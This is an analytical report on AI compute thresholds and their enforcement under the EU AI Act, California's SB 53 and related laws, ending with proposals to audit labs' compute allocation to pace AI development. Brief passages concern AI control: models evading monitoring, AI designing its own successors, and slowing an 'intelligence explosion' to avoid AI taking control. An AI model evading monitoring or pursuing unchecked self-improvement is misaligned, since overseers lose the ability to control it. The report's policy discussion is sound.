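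The company could not rely on the lower estimate indefinitely, because it has to track its actual compute during training. Once it had logged 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, it could hardly claim that 9.0 × 10^24 was still its best estimate. The Act also contains no margin of error. Its threshold is "greater than" 10^25, so a court could decide that a company with a total of 1.01 × 10^25 should have notified, whatever the guidelines allowed. The notification would not show that the model had crossed the threshold, because the total rounds to 1.0 × 10^25 at two significant figures.

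### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. The Commission normally treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold would be at least 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a fraction because a given amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. The new provider's documentation only has to cover the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too.

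If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Modifiers therefore have a reason to want the original figure. A company adapting Llama 3.1 can use up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before it becomes a provider, because Meta published the model's compute. Without that figure or an estimate, the limit would be a quarter of that. Yet businesses that build on a model don't get its training compute from the form, so they have to rely on voluntary disclosure or on estimates like Epoch AI's.

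The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come near any of these limits. On an H100 at 40% utilisation, the 500 GPU-hours that Raza and colleagues allowed for each derivative would be about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a fortieth of even the lowest limit. The Act will therefore do almost nothing about the compute and energy figures that they found missing from derivatives' model cards.

### The argument over a wider count

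The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends a narrow count, and Casper and colleagues a much wider one. The Commission's rules fall between them but are closer to the Forum's:

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calculations to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded versions of a model | Leave out | Leave out if they only taught people something | Count |
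| Private synthetic data | No specific rule | Count, including discarded data | Count |
| Training a teacher model | No specific rule | Leave out | Count |
| Fine-tuning a model only to refuse dangerous requests | No specific rule | Count | Leave out |

The Forum wants to count only the compute that makes the final model more capable, while Casper and two colleagues want a wider count that closes loopholes. Both sides have an interest in the matter. The Forum represents the companies that the thresholds cover. One of the three researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and the other two receive fellowships from it.

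The case for a wider count is strongest for teacher models. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the outputs of an R1 model whose training costs DeepSeek left out of its $5.6 million figure. Under the Commission's rules, a company could train a teacher with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and then a smaller student with 4 × 10^24. If the teacher wrote a trillion tokens for the student, that would add only 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's count. The student would remain under half the threshold even though it had gained some of the teacher's abilities. The Commission's rules partly address this, because the Commission may treat a model that a company uses only internally as being on the market if it is essential to a service for others, so the teacher itself might be covered.

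The case for counting failed experiments is weaker. If regulators counted them all, a newcomer such as Kyutai could cross the threshold with a model that an experienced company could build with a fraction of the compute. The Act uses compute as a sign of a model's abilities, but the total would then measure the company's research effort more than those abilities.

Casper and colleagues also propose that companies file itemised reports of what they counted, what they left out and why. Whichever definition a regulator chose, officials could then add back any activity they thought a company had wrongly excluded. The Commission does not ask for a separate figure for each excluded activity. Casper and colleagues would also add a threshold for development costs, because suppliers' bills are easier to audit than operations run on someone else's machines.

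The industry's rule on precision is stricter than the Commission's. In the example of the model near the threshold, the Forum's 5% limit on approximations would have ruled out the short formula, and the company would have arrived at the figure above 10^25 FLOP.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies had a year to adjust before the Commission could punish them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks and, as a last resort, take a model off the European market. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the Commission can also fine companies for false, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. A company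 that invented a FLOP count or an energy figure would therefore risk a fine, though an honest error within the 30% margin would probably be safe.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not delay these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

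The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their stricter duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Euractiv article mentions no question about training compute or energy.

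The requests followed several security incidents at leading laboratories, which helps to explain these priorities. In September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, and the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about one incident. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any company over a compute or energy record.

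To check a FLOP count, the AI Office would need training logs and people to read them, since a model's test scores give only a rough idea of the compute used to train it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, such as a company leaving a training stage out of its reported compute. IAPS had proposed a similar channel for the American rule.

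## State laws and the dispute over the threshold

American states kept the threshold of 10^26 operations after the federal government dropped it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, almost a year after President Trump revoked Biden's order. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

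### California's two tests

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but imposes lighter duties.

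SB 53 calls a model "frontier" if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A second test, based on revenue, decides how much the developer has to do:

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |
| Main duties | Publish a short report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents | The same, plus publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
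| Civil penalty | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A small company that adapts someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing the company itself has used or intends to use. In Europe, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider once it uses a third of the original compute.

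The bill's sponsors narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. California therefore needs a new law to change its threshold, whereas the European Commission can change the EU threshold without one.

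### Who does the counting

SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their training compute to anyone. The report published with each new model must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not include a FLOP count, GPU-hours or an energy figure. The law also has no equivalent of the European duty to notify the authorities when a model crosses the threshold. Each company counts its own operations, and if it concludes that the total is below 10^26, it does not have to report that.

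The law also leaves much of the counting method open. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 on generating private training data. The stages that California names total 9.5 × 10^25, which is under the threshold. The European Commission also counts private synthetic data, which would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26. Unlike the federal proposal of 2024, SB 53 also doesn't specify whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two. A company whose software counts the pair as one could record a run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP as 9 × 10^25.

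An outsider would have trouble discovering that a company had miscounted its compute. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use from the state's public records law. The Attorney General can investigate, but would first need a reason to suspect an error. A tip would most likely come from an employee, since the law protects certain staff who report dangers or violations.

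A company that wrongly decided it was exempt could be penalised for failing to publish the required documents. A developer just above the revenue threshold could be fined up to $1 million per violation, far less than the European maximum. California's Attorney General appears to have announced no penalties under SB 53 as of early December 2026.

### New York's first version, and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. For a model to count as frontier, this version required both 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as frontier if its computing cost more than $5 million. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed,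 $5 million buys 2.5 million GPU-hours, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 needed.

Better chips weaken a cost test but not a FLOP test, because they make the same computation cheaper. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 10^26 FLOP would take 73 million GPU-hours and cost $146 million at $2 an hour. NVIDIA later ran the same design roughly four times as fast per chip. At that speed, the computation would take 17 million GPU-hours and cost $67 million, even at $4 an hour. The model would then meet the compute threshold but not the cost threshold.

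Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Her office said the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of those in the bill the legislature had passed. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed with a law that also draws heavily on SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), traces both the New York and Illinois frameworks to California's. It describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The compute threshold is a problem for this approach because a company that decides it is below the threshold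 has no framework or evidence to disclose.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler set out the main defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that regulators should use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use tests and risk assessments to decide what precautions a model needs.

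Compute is practical in this role because it is quantifiable, it rises with a model's abilities, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Tests of dangerous abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before a model exists, and they cost too much to run on every small model. Heim and Koessler also argue that outsiders can verify compute. That may be true in principle, but the state laws do not use outside verification.

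*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why the filter seemed to work so well. As long as progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs, developers needed more and more chips and electricity, and regulators could track those resources to see who was scaling up. Scaling laws also gave a rough forecast of what the next model could do, so governments had time to prepare. In this argument, electricity and compute both indicate who is training large models, but the state laws used only compute.

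When a threshold serves as a first filter, catching some harmless models is acceptable because closer scrutiny will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious failure because the model never gets that scrutiny. The dispute is therefore largely about how often a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

### More ability from fewer operations

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues that this could happen often. She considers the link between compute and risk highly uncertain and quick to change. She thinks those who rely on fixed thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She recommends thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

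Part of her evidence is that small models keep overtaking larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates with 180 billion, although Falcon was only months older. Parameters exaggerate the difference, because Meta trained its small model on far more text:

Falcon: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

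Llama 3 had less than a twentieth of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. That saving would still be large enough to take a model from well above a legal threshold to well below it.

In 2025, Epoch AI pointed to three developments that further weaken the link between a model's training compute and its abilities. Distillation lets a small model acquire some of a larger one's abilities without repeating its training. Developers can also use compute to generate synthetic data that improves the training material, and this compute may not appear in the new model's total. Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability for relatively little compute.

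Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 show the effect of later training stages. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3, the company's reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps mean little. The twelve-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss, and based on pretraining loss alone, GPT-4.5 should have scored higher.

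These three problems need different remedies. California already counts reinforcement learning, so a developer can't leave that compute out, although a threshold chosen with pretraining in mind may now be too high. A broader count would deal with synthetic data. For distillation, the New York legislature's approach of tracing a model's ancestry seems more promising than any count of the student's own operations, if officials can identify the teacher model.

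### How many models each threshold would catch

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also forecast that a fixed threshold would catch more models each year. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about ten models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 would by 2030.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also considers a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date. A law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But a company could apply the rule only if it knew the size of the largest run, and leading developers have stopped publishing that figure. A regulator would therefore have to collect every developer's compute totals and announce the threshold.

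Growing compute budgets and better algorithms have opposite effects on how many models a fixed threshold covers. Suppose new methods let developers reach a given level of ability with a third of the compute. A model that used to take 2 × 10^26 FLOP would then take about 7 × 10^25 and fall outside California's law. Meanwhile, developers with more chips would push other models over the threshold. The law would cover more models than before but still miss some that are as capable as those it was written for. Lawmakers worried about covering too many models would raise the threshold, while those worried about missing capable ones would lower it.

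### Anthropic's statement

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of its training compute were typically too high. He did not give a total for any model or say how the compute was counted.

If Anthropic counted training compute as SB 53 requires, most of its 2026 models are not "frontier models" under California law. The law would still cover the company if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, which it probably has. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model separately, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for most of its releases, though it documents them anyway. Another company could lawfully release an equally capable model without a report.

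Kaplan's wording leaves room for larger models. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates training compute on LessWrong, pointed out in the discussion under backslashN's post that "most" is compatible with a higher total for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable line. He also revised his own estimate for the Opus 4 models, the tier below. His old and new assumptions about active parameters and training tokens can be put into the short formula:

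Before: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The first estimate is three times California's threshold and the second is below it. Nesov had worked from the hardware, Anthropic's prices and its likely profit margins, which is about all an outsider can use. He changed his mind only because the company volunteered a one-sentence statement. Without that statement, a regulator relying on public evidence would have been just as wrong about whether the law applied.

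Anthropic had made a similar disclosure before. Willison (2025) quotes a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. After Mollick published an article, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger. Both times, the company said which side of the threshold its models were on but gave no number that anyone could check.

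Readers on LessWrong worried most about international agreements. backslashN took the statement as bad news for proposals to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. One of these, Plan A, would have developers share their algorithmic advances, assuming governments were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov, who was less alarmed, supposed that the first version of Fable had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since would cut this by a factor of three. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successors would take more.

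Kaplan does not conclude that governments should ignore compute, which he calls perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and pass each one only when they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that such limits could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. He would judge models by their final abilities, their capacity to evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI they do. He would also give independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes. Heim and Koessler would ultimately rely on evaluations too, using compute to choose which models to evaluate. For that purpose, Kaplan's statement is a stronger argument against setting the threshold at 10^26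 operations than against counting operations at all.

### The proposal for a federal line at 10^25

Anthropic's draft of a federal law uses a lower threshold than California's. The company had been circulating the draft in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft classes models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. The EU uses the same figure, and California's is ten times higher.

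David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected the next day. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that smaller developers would pay for safeguards meant for much more powerful systems, and that established companies could absorb those costs more easily. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

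Kaplan's statement four days later makes the figure of 10^27 doubtful as a description of the frontier in general. It may be right for a few of the largest models. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that Mythos was plausibly among the first models big enough to use that much compute. The reasoning is that a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters, trained on 120 tokens for each of them, would need

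6 × (1.2 × 10^12) × (144 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP.

This is the amount of compute that a model of the supposed size could use effectively, and Anthropic may have used much less. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold or below it. A law that started at 10^27 would have excluded nearly all of them.

Sacks has a better argument about cost. The arithmetic used for New York's cost test puts a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million to $15 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price will keep falling. The bill might not burden many small companies in its first year, but it is fair to say that a fixed threshold "eventually" would.

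California's revenue test is one way to meet this objection without raising the compute threshold, because it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most of the duties. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would count as small, however capable its models were.

Companies that sell in the European Union already have to compare their compute totals with 10^25, so an American law with the same threshold would require little extra counting, though its other duties would still cost money. Anthropic's proposal would also cover more of its own models than California's law does, which counts against the suspicion that it chose the number for its own convenience. However, a large company can gain from a rule that costs its smaller rivals more.

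After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic did agree to rewrite another part of the draft, a provision that would override some state laws. The company called the wording "not precise enough", The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Depending on the new wording, a federal law could leave California's threshold in place or replace it.

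### California's review

California had begun to reconsider its own law by then. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the governor ordered new safety rules on 18 September, two years after vetoing the tougher bill. Four outside experts advised the state's Government Operations Agency, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University.

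Two months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the results. The agency recommends that the state take over setting baseline standards from the companies, and that independent testers check models during training, development and use. It also wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

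The announced recommendations do not include a new compute threshold. The baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", and if the legislature took that literally, companies would have to meet them whether or not they trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. The legislature would still need a way to decide which models justify the cost of continuous independent testing. Singer and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

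SB 53 also has a procedure for revising the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that let a company know early whether it is covered, and that people outside the company can verify. The revenue test comes fairly close to being verifiable by outsiders, since auditors already check large companies' accounts, but California has no comparable record for training compute.

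## Proposals to audit how AI companies use their chips

In the second half of 2026, people who wanted to slow AI development began asking for something like a set of financial accounts, showing how a company divides all its computing capacity among research, training and serving customers. Like a financial audit, these accounts would cover the whole company over a period, whereas a compute threshold applies to one model at a time. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index had added a question about compute allocation in 2025, but only as one of many indicators of openness.

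Much of the pressure came from inside the industry. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of ability (*How to pace the US frontier*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

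A limit on individual training runs would miss much of the computing used to develop a model. The final runs for Olmo 3 and Moshi each took less than a fifth of the project's GPU-hours. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if governments only delayed large runs, researchers would keep finding better methods. He calls the unused methods a "software overhang". Progress could come in a burst once the large runs resumed, and other countries or companies might have stolen the methods by then.

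Lifland wants to include experiments in the accounting because they make future models more capable. Schwartz and colleagues had earlier counted them among the resources used to produce a result, but the European Commission leaves most of them out.

### Anthropic's figures for a week in July

Five days after Amodei's essay, his company, Anthropic, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It measures how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute, but not energy use. Anthropic included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", so a future agreement to slow down AI development could rely on it (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

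About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the sample to 13–20 July. Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute that equally advanced safety and capability as capability work.

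The two news reports also differ on what a 12% figure measures. KSL reports that safety's share rose to 12% within the research that AI carried out itself, which would suggest that Anthropic's AI agents devoted proportionally more computing to safety than the company as a whole did. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took 12% of all research compute, which would mean that people still directed most of it.

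The figures describe one week. If a large training run was under way, safety's share would have been smaller than in a quieter week. The 6% is also safety's share of computing for AI research only, not of all Anthropic's computing. Without a total in GPU-hours, nobody can convert these percentages into training compute or energy.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to a document it prepared for investors (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of it went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. If the July week was typical and both documents define research in the same way, safety work cost roughly $270 million to $530 million in those six months. Those are large assumptions, and a share of spending can differ from a share of chip time because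 chips cost different amounts to rent. But the filing is a more dependable source than a company's blog because investors can sue over false statements in it.

Outsiders can themselves try to estimate how AI developers split their computing between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how it estimates the computing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory each use for research and for running models. The estimates cover the computing each developer uses rather than what it owns, because some developers rent most of their chips. Dividing the research share into safety and capability work requires knowing what each job was for.

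Anthropic plans to let outsiders check how it divides its compute. It says it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the three measurements. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together. According to EconoTimes, the company discussed using such figures to reserve some compute for safety and to limit the share available to AI research agents.

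### Logging every GPU-hour

In November, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, proposed a fuller system called verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland made the general argument for it on 10 November, and a week later *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how a company could carry it out.

The company would begin with a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. Each entry would record one workload, classed as research, serving outside users, running models internally, or monitoring. It would show who started the job, when it ran and on what kind of chip. A research entry would also identify the code and data, and list any jobs and AI agents that the job had started, so that someone could trace automated work back to its origin. For model use, the database would hold the number of tokens and usually a transcript,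 except where a customer has arranged for the company to keep no data.

Dean and Larsen chose GPU-hours, the unit in Meta's emissions tables, over the operations counted in the laws. That makes sense for a whole company, because it already has to assign chips to jobs, and counting the operations in thousands of dissimilar jobs would take much more work. A log of GPU-hours by chip type would also give a climate researcher most of the data needed to estimate energy use, though the public would see only the summary.

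The next step is to convert time on different chips to a single unit, such as hours on NVIDIA's H100. The conversion ratio can vary with the job, so no single ratio is correct. For pretraining the DeepSeek-V3 design, one hour on NVIDIA's GB300 was worth about four on the H800.

The choice matters when a company uses newer chips for one purpose and older chips for another. Suppose it has 50,000 new chips doing research and 100,000 old ones serving customers. If each new chip counts as four old ones, research takes

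(50,000 × 4) ÷ (50,000 × 4 + 100,000) ≈ 67% of its compute.

If each counts as two, research takes 50%. Dean and Larsen would therefore have companies publish their conversion ratios.

The company would also estimate how much of its capacity was idle, including spare chips, downtime and new machines not yet in use. Leaving this idle capacity out of the allocation would raise every other category's share. Idle machines also mattered in BLOOM's accounting, where they added to emissions.

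### What counts as capability research

The company would then sort its workloads into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, using a mixture of AI and human judgement. Capability work would include training better models, running experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, and using models internally for any of these purposes. Dean and Larsen would count a workload as capability work if it improved capabilities at all, even if it also improved safety.

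Dean and Larsen's definition is stricter than the rule Reuters attributed to Anthropic, which counted work as capability when it served both aims equally. A project that was mostly about safety but slightly improved a model might count as safety under Anthropic's rule and as capability under Dean and Larsen's, so Anthropic's 6% could be lower by their definition.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They want a definition that experts would apply in roughly the same way, and under which cutting capabilities work would slow progress. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions, but they reject it because companies would have less room for safety research, and because letting customers use the models spreads power and shows the public what the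 models can do. If the boundary proved too hard to judge, they would drop some exemptions, such as the one for narrow safety work.

Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that no such definition can perfectly separate the jobs that end up improving a model from those that don't. The European Commission's rules on training compute raise a related difficulty, because a provider has to decide whether an experiment only taught people something. But a company adding up one model's training compute can leave out most of its other work, while an allocation has to put every job in some category, so disputed cases always affect the result.

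Dean and Larsen illustrate the finished product with invented figures, and show how the same invented company might look after moving compute away from capability research:

| Use of compute (invented example) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
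| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows add up to the capability total, which falls from 66% to 20%. The company would keep using all its chips except the 7% that were already idle, and could earn more from customers while it slowed its research. A limit on the total number of chips would not give it that option.

In a blog version of the proposal with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (extremely fast progress as AI systems improve themselves) by about a year. They call the estimate rough. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, so they say governments should use the time to agree on something more durable. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

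### Publishing and checking the result

Under the proposal, a company might publish how it allocated its compute every two weeks. It would explain its method, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

Such a sample works well for large mistakes. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged to wrongly classified projects, the chance of picking at least one of them in 30 draws would be

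1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 26%, but the mistake would also affect the total much less. Readers would still have to recognise from a short description that the project was misclassified.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, and moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible. That order seems sensible, because SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with a computing bill of $8.9 billion in six months.

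An independent auditor would then verify the figures. Lifland divides this task into confirming that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company reported and confirming that the company used no other compute. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong incentives to misreport, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

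Lifland would prefer the results to be public, but he considers this less necessary than having auditors check them. By contrast, researchers who asked for carbon figures wanted one published in every paper or model card, and hardly anyone proposed having an inspector check them.

Setting up the system would also take much longer than disclosing each model's training compute, which Ritchie requests. But readers could not learn from that disclosure how much compute a company was putting into its next model.

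### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Compute is an input, and a company can get more from the same GPU-hours if its methods improve. A slowdown agreement could instead limit a result of training, such as pretraining loss. As a model reads a text it has not seen before, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next:

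loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are those probabilities. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in ten, its loss would be about 2.3. At one in eight it would be about 2.1, so a lower loss means better prediction.

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, using its own code as the test text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The main attraction of loss as a measure is that a compute record alone could not have shown how much of that fall came from better methods. This has mattered more since Anthropic disclosed that some of its leading models had needed less training compute than outsiders believed.

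Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test without the code it used. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison of two companies' model losses would require using the same text and adjusting for token size. An evaluator inside each company could run such a test, which would probably be quicker than sorting every job on the company's chips.

More fundamentally, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the abilities a model gains in later stages of training. This is why Anthropic's Jared Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Unlike a limit on loss, a cap on capability research would cover the GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning, but it would not account for better methods. An agreement that used both would leave fewer gaps than either alone, but determining whether progress had slowed would still require Kaplan's preferred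 measures, which include a model's final abilities.

### California's proposed cap

In early December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator, Josh Becker, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. The bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and the companies would have to submit monthly safety reports for independent verification. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the caps "speed limits".

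The effect of a cap could depend on how self-improvement is defined. If the definition covered only research that AI carries out itself, then on the EconoTimes reading, Anthropic spent at most 12% of its compute on self-improvement in the July week, and a 15% cap would not have required any reduction. If it covered all capability research, the hypothetical company in Dean and Larsen's example would have to cut that research by more than three quarters.

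A cap on a share also lets research grow with the company. If a laboratory doubled its capacity, a 20% cap would allow as much research computing as a 40% cap had before. The state could respond with quarterly adjustments, but officials would need to know each company's total compute as well as its percentages.

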